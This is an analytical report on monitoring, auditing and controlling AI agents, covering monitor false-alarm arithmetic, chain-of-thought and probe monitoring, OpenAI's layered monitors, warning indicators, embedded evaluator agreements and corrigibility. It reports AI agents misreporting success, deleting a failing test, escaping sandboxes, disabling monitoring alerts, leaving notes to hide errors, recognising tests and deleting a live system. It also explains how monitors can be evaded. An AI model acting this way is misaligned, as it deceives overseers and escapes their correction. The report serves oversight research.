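Anyone can search the open internet for strange website registrations, leaked passwords or software changes that arrive faster than a person could type. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations with AI systems that users published. These transcripts can't show how common the behaviour is, since people are more likely to post a conversation in which something went wrong.

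A fixed set of records is better for that purpose. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation where she works. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then announced that it had finished converting the set.

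Victims may know that something is wrong without knowing that an AI system caused it. Hugging Face announced its breach before anyone had identified the attackers. According to Diario TI, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered this only on 28 September. The police had the report for those ten weeks but may have had no reason to connect it with an AI company.

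Staff know things that logs don't record, such as which safeguards a team has switched off to meet a deadline. They can also misjudge a warning, as OpenAI staff did in June when they advised that the flagged tests didn't need to stop. Some may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

Customers can help without making a formal complaint. OpenAI has used AI models to check users' reactions for signs that a model has failed them, including failures they hadn't noticed. This method works less well when the model harms someone else, because a founder hiding a payment from investors would be pleased with an agent that helped him.

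### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate is common to all searches for rare events. The number of alerts each day is

(10 × 0.95) + (9,999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 10,010

Only 9 or 10 of these alerts are real, fewer than 1 in 1,000. The monitor flags only about one harmless run in a thousand, but there are a million harmless runs for every dangerous one. For half the alerts to be real, it would have to flag only about one harmless run in a million.

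The same monitor's alerts would be much more reliable if misbehaviour were as common as Zhang found. If 2 per cent of the 10 million runs were bad, it would catch 190,000 of them and raise 9,800 false alarms, so about 95 per cent of its alerts would be real. A monitor that works well on everyday cheating may therefore not be useful for finding a rare attack.

Published results fall between these extremes. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98 per cent of the reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. Only 40 per cent of the alerts were therefore real, and that share would fall if reward hacking were rarer than in the logs studied.

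OpenAI's own monitoring produced far fewer alerts. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of agent runs, and none at the highest severity. A developer can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more real cases, and the number of alerts can't show how many it missed.

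#### Staffing and second-stage review

If a person needs 10 minutes to check an alert, 10,000 alerts take about 1,670 hours. That is a day's work for more than 200 people, nearly all of it spent on harmless runs. People who have dismissed 900 alerts in a row may also check the next one less carefully.

A second monitor could check the alerts before people see them. Suppose it passes on 95 per cent of the real alerts and only 1 per cent of the false ones.

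| Stage | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| Flagged by both monitors | 9 | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |

Three people could now check every remaining alert in a day, but the developer misses about one dangerous run in 10 instead of one in 20. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor can recognise the first one's mistakes. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, most of the false alarms may get through. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports Anthropic's warning that AI judges may favour models from their own developer, which is a reason to use a second monitor from another developer.

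Thorough review can be expensive even after an incident, when investigators know what they are looking for. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the independent investigators of the July attack spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the agents' records. Some transcripts were as long as a shelf of books.

#### Automatic responses

The number of false alarms also limits what a developer can let a monitor do by itself. If a monitor wrongly flags 10,000 of 10 million runs, most users could tolerate a pause of a few minutes, but not having their work deleted or their accounts closed. It therefore makes sense to reserve drastic measures for alerts that hold up under further review.

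OpenAI can automatically pause some work after a critical alert. Because of false alarms, it pages staff at night only for alerts from the training of its most advanced models. It is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The agent would then have to wait for a sleeping or overworked reviewer instead of continuing.

### The state of chain-of-thought monitoring

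Monitoring the chain of thought has worked well partly because models often write their intentions there explicitly. Many agents in the July attack wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. A monitor reading those words would have had much clearer evidence than one that saw only network traffic.

Training can remove evidence of misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. If a model gets a lower score whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* therefore treats the disappearance of visible misbehaviour as ambiguous, since the model may have improved or may only have become better at hiding it.

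OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour in training, to avoid teaching the model to hide that behaviour. But a model that cheats successfully is still rewarded unless the developer fixes the task. The policy is also easy to break by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally scored chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

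OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. In October, it wrote that Astra and other advanced models had gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. This makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent behaviour, though it doesn't show that Astra is hiding anything.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it is honest. Diario TI reports METR's finding that, in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. The monitor may have judged the actions acceptable because it had read the model's reasons for them. This was a single incident, but it suggests that developers should have one monitor read the reasoning and another judge the actions alone.

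#### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network calculates while processing text. Researchers record the activations when a model cheats and when it works honestly, then train a small program, called a probe, to distinguish the two. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect the hacking as it happens.

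Probes learn from known examples, so they may miss new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore sends a random 5 per cent of the activity its probes classify as harmless for further review. If reviewers found three serious cases in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in all. This is one of the few ways to find out what a monitor misses without waiting for an accident.

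#### OpenAI's October publication

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of monitoring, beginning with these probes. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the monitored agent's full history. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Each layer costs more than the last but examines fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* notes that the most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

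OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in the July incident with these monitors switched on. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the real incident. That would have been enough time to act, although OpenAI again had the benefit of hindsight.

Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. One success doesn't establish how often the monitors catch such incidents, and OpenAI has not published a detection rate.

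METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system and found that it may have missed about 10 per cent of the internal coding traffic it should have reviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts during two coding tasks, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

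These results matter more as people do less of the monitoring. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, say that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that AI developers use internally. They want developers to show that the monitors cover every internal use, can detect a rogue system and are trustworthy. Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch, so their reliability depends partly on how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones.

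### Indications and warning

A developer's alerts describe particular runs, but governments need a way to judge whether many separate reports add up to a growing danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use to anticipate threats such as invasions.

Analysts first list the events they would expect to see before the threat arrives, which are called indicators. For example, an army might move field hospitals to the border before an invasion. Evidence that an indicator has happened, such as a photograph showing that the hospitals have moved, is called an indication. Writing the list in advance makes it harder to explain away inconvenient evidence later.

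The institute proposes seven indicators of loss of control:

- Scheming behind an appearance of alignment.
- Manipulation of vulnerable users or operators, including coordination with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts.
- Self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or replacement.
- Acquiring resources without permission, such as access rights or outside help.
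- Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, as the key-collecting agent did.
- Drift, a gradual loss of alignment as developers deploy and update a system.

It says all seven have already appeared somewhere in experiments, research or real use. The warning level depends on where they appear and how serious they are.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
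| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

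The method is meant for policymakers who can't assess the technical details but need to know when to ask questions or intervene. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the report's three authors, says that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, an ability that may be starting to break down at level 4. Her co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili expects control to erode gradually while systems appear normal most of the time, so waiting for a dramatic crisis could mean acting too late.

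The July attack, which came after the report, shows how hard the levels can be to apply. The agents took credentials without permission, coordinated outside human control, falsified records and did measurable harm. Under the written criteria, much of this belongs at level 4. But the attack came from a test, and OpenAI could still stop the agents, so Verma's question about reversibility points to level 3 or below. Policymakers would need to decide which criterion takes priority before the next incident. Otherwise, each side could choose the level that suits it.

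More monitoring could also raise the warning level even if the danger hadn't changed, just as a city that installs speed cameras will record more speeding. To interpret a rise in reports, analysts would need to know how many runs people had examined and how closely.

### An international monitoring body based on open sources

Analysts can use indications and warning to organise evidence, but somebody has to collect it. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would collect it independently of AI developers and any single government. It would begin with open-source intelligence, which is evidence that investigators can gather without secret access. Human rights investigators, for example, use satellite images and social media posts to work out where an attack took place.

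The proposal draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security and nuclear non-proliferation. It distinguishes two dangers. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources for itself. In the second, a legitimately deployed agent goes beyond its intended role while the institution's staff gradually stop checking its work. Bollinger and colleagues think the second deserves more attention in the near term because existing systems can cause it. They describe an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

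They rate 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Two get high marks for both: users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour, and work that goes far beyond what the task needs, such as an agent using the skills of a state hacking team to tidy a spreadsheet. Procurement records and budgets are also easy to obtain and could show that an institution is handing more decisions to AI, but they are less revealing. Round-the-clock activity gets a low mark for how much it would reveal because it is easy to imitate.

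The body would be federated, so organisations in different countries would contribute to it without answering to one headquarters. Its teams would combine AI researchers, open-source investigators and people who know the institutions where AI agents work. Government AI safety institutes would help it get information that companies don't publish. Bollinger and colleagues say philanthropists could fund the first steps now, and they consider lasting funding from outside the AI industry the single most valuable measure.

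#### Why monitoring stands apart from regulation and response

The body would find evidence, test detection methods and warn policymakers, researchers and the public. Regulators would still make and enforce rules, and other organisations would deal with emergencies. A strong argument for this division is that people share more with someone who can't punish them. American pilots, for example, report near misses confidentially to NASA, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules and can penalise pilots.

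Monitoring and enforcement also need different standards of evidence. A monitor should be able to raise a concern when there is a one-in-ten chance of real trouble, but a regulator that fined companies on such evidence would lose in court. If the same office did both jobs, it might wait for proof before warning anyone. It might also be slow to report a failure of its own rules.

Keeping emergency response separate makes an international body easier to create, because the body can begin collecting public evidence without any government giving foreigners the power to enter a data centre or disconnect a company. The drawback is that the people who receive a warning may do nothing, as happened inside OpenAI in June. The body would need an agreed recipient for each kind of warning, and that recipient should be required to reply.

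#### How much open sources could reveal

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone aren't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most useful traces are in companies' private logs. Their claim that outsiders could monitor the main signals without developers' cooperation is therefore too optimistic. They themselves rate the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections or copies of a system as low unless investigators have regulatory access. Cloud providers can see traffic to their models much better than the public can.

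Before the July attack, outside investigators would have had little chance of finding the agents' message board, which was inside OpenAI's systems. Once agents copied private data to public pages on Hugging Face, investigators might have found the data, but they would still have needed OpenAI's records to identify who was responsible. An open-source body would probably be more useful for connecting incidents at several companies than for stopping a fast attack at one of them.

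### Privacy, secrecy and the duty to share

Better monitoring means reading more of what people do with AI, and an agent's records may include an employee's medical appointment or a customer's unreleased product. OpenAI therefore monitors customers' use differently from its own internal use. Its customer monitoring can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can leave a monitor with less context. These limits protect people from unnecessary surveillance but make a slow pattern of misbehaviour harder to detect.

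Cloud providers could reduce the intrusion by starting with account and usage records and examining content only when they had a specific reason. Even usage records are sensitive, because a rival could infer from a sudden rise in computing that a company is training a new model. Developers also have legitimate reasons to hide details that would help someone defeat their monitors, but they can use the same secrecy to hide embarrassing results. In METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, each company could redact, before publication, information it considered confidential.

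The companies with the best signals of misalignment have little duty to share them. A cloud provider that reports a customer's odd behaviour may lose the customer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Incident-reporting laws help once a company recognises an incident, but the company may not understand an early signal. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence of an attack, and for days neither could identify the whole attack.

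Banking offers one model for sharing such evidence. In many countries, banks must report suspicious payments to a financial intelligence unit, which can combine reports from several banks and pass the serious cases to the police. A similar unit for AI could receive usage records from cloud providers and alerts from developers, under strict rules on who may read them. But banks that fear penalties for not reporting tend to report too much, and an AI unit would receive many false alarms for the same reason. It would need to publish how many of its reports were confirmed as real incidents, so that lawmakers could judge whether the results justified the loss of privacy.

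## Independent audits of AI developers

Most of what the public knows about a developer's monitors comes from the developer, which built them, tested them and chose which results to publish. An independent auditor could check those results. Similarly, investors want auditors to check a company's accounts because the managers who prepare them benefit if the accounts look good.

Outsiders have mostly checked AI by testing a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack, which arose much earlier in development. Nearly all the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testers would never have seen it. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for scheming, wants developers to host embedded evaluators,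 who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal models, records and staff.

### What an auditor would check

An auditor looking for misalignment would examine at least five things:

- The model, to see whether it misbehaves when a test gives it a reason and an opportunity.
- Its training, to see what the developer rewarded. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research says auditors need this access to learn whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown test.
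- Its use inside the company, including what agents have permission to do and what they have done.
- The monitors, including how much of that work they cover and what they miss.
- The safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case divides a large claim into smaller ones that people can check. For a bridge, the smaller claims might be that the steel can carry 40 tonnes and that no lorry above 40 tonnes will cross. An auditor would test the steel and look at how the owner keeps heavier lorries off. The auditor would also look for anything the argument leaves out, such as whether the river is washing away the foundations.

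Developers change their models and monitors constantly, so an audit can soon go out of date. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent problems.

### Testing one claim from a safety case

Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

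1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claim 3 depends heavily on claim 4, because a clean record means little if nobody could have seen an attempt.

An auditor of claim 3 would first have to define its terms. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had turned off some monitoring alerts during two coding tasks. Whether that counts as attempted subversion depends on whether the definition requires intent. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. That happened in training, so a developer could say it falls outside "internal use". The auditor and developer should agree on definitions before the auditor opens the records,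 or the developer could exclude such cases afterward.

One confirmed attempt would defeat the claim, but no number of harmless runs can prove it. Suppose the auditor reads n randomly chosen runs and finds no attempt. The highest rate of attempts, p, that is still reasonably compatible with this result (at 95 per cent confidence) comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no attempts, the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent. For a developer that runs 10 million tasks a day, that would be 10,000 attempts a day. Reading a random sample can therefore show that attempts are uncommon, but not that there were none.

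The auditor also needs to estimate how likely the developer would have been to notice an attempt. One way to do this is to plant realistic fake attempts and count how many the monitors catch. If the logs cover 90 per cent of internal use and the monitors catch 80 per cent of the planted cases, a real attempt has about a 72 per cent chance of detection. The chance that the monitors miss all of five independent attempts is 0.28⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. But they would miss all five if a model could identify which work was unlogged and made every attempt there.

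| What the auditor finds | What it does to claim 3 |
|---|---|
| An agent deliberately disabled a monitor | Defeats it |
| A tenth of internal use left no records | Limits it to the other nine tenths |
| The monitors missed half of the planted attempts | Makes a clean record weak evidence |
| The auditor's own search of nearly complete records found nothing | Supports it |

### When a model recognises the test

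Claim 2 depends on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the higher emissions in normal driving by measuring them on ordinary roads.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to consider a written rule against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed such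 remarks and decreased when the researchers added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were in a test.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also write that they may be in a test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 12 of Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs. It could have recognised the test in other runs without saying so in its output.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 80 per cent of tests. It misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of those, but in 10 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real work. The auditor would measure

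(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2.08%

In real work, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 10 per cent. If the next version recognised 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate would fall to about 0.2 per cent, even if the model behaved no better in real work.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can try to stop it from recognising a test by finding the activations that accompany this recognition, suppressing them and running the test again. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* mentions that evaluators have used this method on Claude Mythos Preview. If misbehaviour rises sharply, the original result was probably misleading. Otherwise, the original result is more convincing, although the auditor may have suppressed the wrong activations. Auditors also have good reason to ask for records of real internal work, which are the closest thing to observing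 how the model behaves outside tests.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July attack shows that outsiders may be able to check very little even when a company cooperates. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and six in total after later invitations. If they had divided the roughly 1,300 transcripts among themselves and each read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript.

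One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents they relied on instead often gave results that were "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An auditor can check such results by having people read a random sample of the same transcripts and counting how often they disagree with the agents. This also takes time, and the sample may miss the few transcripts that matter most.

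More days would not have solved every problem, because the agreed scope left out the agents' training.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, but the review had limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They had not checked the repairs OpenAI said it had made.

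### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess the four claims. It will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detectability.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors.
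- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main stage of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will study models' internals during training to help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. The company will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the role looks much like contract work. METR fills an important gap by covering the stage of development that the July investigators could not examine. It can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected.

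The limits are clearest in Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Apollo can see relevant code, training data and rewards, and can query intermediate versions of a model, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical reasons, security or intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may then explain how much the redactions matter.

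Under an extra rule for employee statements, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the relevant logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

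### The September pledge and other standards

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, set out what such a promise should involve. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

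The letter recommends using evaluators who have no other significant business with the developer and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It also recommends that several organisations take part and state where they disagree. Evaluators would be able to publish their evidence and speak promptly to the company's board. They would also be protected from retaliation and have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work.

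METR made its own proposal in October. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment there will be "less expansive" than this proposal.

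Anthropic announced broader audit terms on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

| | Evaluator Forum's conditions | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
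| Systems and records | Same as senior staff doing similar work | Much the same as the company's risk assessors | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
| Main exclusions | Data belonging to customers and other third parties | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Direct and one to one | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI |
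| Redactions | Temporary, for a few stated reasons | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Evaluator may comment on redactions | Requires transparency generally | Yes, and may call them unjustified | Yes, by explaining their effect |

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer might be reluctant to criticise a manager once the company knows about the conversation. Von Arx also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters because staff often mention a problem to one another before anyone writes a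 formal report.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the July investigators and is one of three safety employees the company has since fired. He says Altman's pledge was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors will have deep access to the most sensitive tools and models relevant to the claims they are checking.

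A company can reasonably want to keep valuable secrets from people who might later work for a rival, and Apollo doesn't need every message at OpenAI to assess one claim about training. The terms also improve on the summer pilot, since Apollo can explain how redactions affect its work. But the lack of an accepted standard doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of its chief executive's pledge. The Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had shown that a competitor could offer more. If OpenAI means this as a first phase, it could set a date for letting assessors talk privately with any employee who agrees.

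### Conflicts of interest and Google's approach

Broad access doesn't guarantee an independent auditor. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group. The Evaluator Forum's rule against evaluators having other significant business with a developer would seem to rule Accenture out. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay for the work directly.

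The rule has a precedent in accounting. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. METR has less reason to please a developer because it accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, METR's *Featured Research* says that companies have given it free access and computing credits.

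Other organizations that evaluate Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Even METR's tier allows substantial redactions, as with its estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

Google has taken part in company-level reviews too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's unpublished information only with that company's approval.

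*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results. Such an environment can let an evaluator test a model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. This would make it harder for a developer to train on the questions, but it wouldn't reveal how agents behave inside the company.

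### Who should run the audits

Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, but it leaves out consequences for the developer. Apollo can publish a report if it finds that one of OpenAI's four claims is false, but OpenAI still decides whether to change anything. The table compares three ways of organising audits on those criteria and on consequences.

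| | Independence | Access | Competence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Weak, because the developer chooses the auditor | Sometimes deep, but on the developer's terms | Strong specialists, but few of them | Mainly bad publicity |
| Industry body | Doubtful, because the industry would fund it | Could become more consistent | Could afford specialists | Still unsettled |
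| Law | Potentially strong | Potentially a legal right | Limited by the same shortage of specialists | Penalties, if lawmakers provide them |

#### The White House Accord

Most current audits are voluntary. OpenAI cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September accord on auditing, as one reason for its November agreements, so the accord may already have had some effect. But it is not legally enforceable, and it lets each company negotiate its own terms. A developer that disliked one auditor's report could choose a more lenient auditor next time. Competitive pressure has already led Anthropic to drop its voluntary pledge to pause.

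#### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to launch an industry body by early 2027 that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies modelled the body on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms.

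Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the industry, and a government agency supervises FINRA itself. The proposed AI body, which has been compared to FINRA, would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are still undecided. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

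Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, though he suggested this could later become compulsory (Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). A review before release would again have missed OpenAI's research model, so the body would also need to cover internal use.

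Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, which could attract specialists and pay for large tests. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, accuses the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but the worry is fair if three companies write rules that their rivals must follow. As a remedy, developers could pay a fixed levy into a fund whose independent board assigns the auditors, so that no company could reward or punish an auditor for a particular report.

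#### State and federal law

A law could give auditors a right of access and penalise companies that obstruct them. Lawmakers are considering several approaches. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence gives developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would require auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Illinois has taken up an audit measure, SB 315.

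The main federal proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November to add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could still require more thorough audits. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

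Law seems the best way to make audits independent and give them consequences, but it can't quickly increase the number of people who can do them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Anthropic, which has given independent researchers employee-level access, compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that banks get whole teams and that six people can't audit a frontier developer.

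If a legislature required full audits of every developer at once, it might get hurried reports from inexperienced auditors. It could instead start by requiring audits of a few claims about the most capable internal models, including the claim that monitors cover all use of them, and add other claims as more people learn to check them.

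## Shutting a system down

A monitor or auditor can find a dangerous system, but someone still has to stop it. That could fail because the system resists, or because people lack working controls or are unwilling to use them.

### Would a system accept shutdown?

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Staying on is an instrumental goal for most agents because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for a way to give an agent a goal without also giving it a reason to stay on. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent wouldn't try to take control of the switch, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working either.

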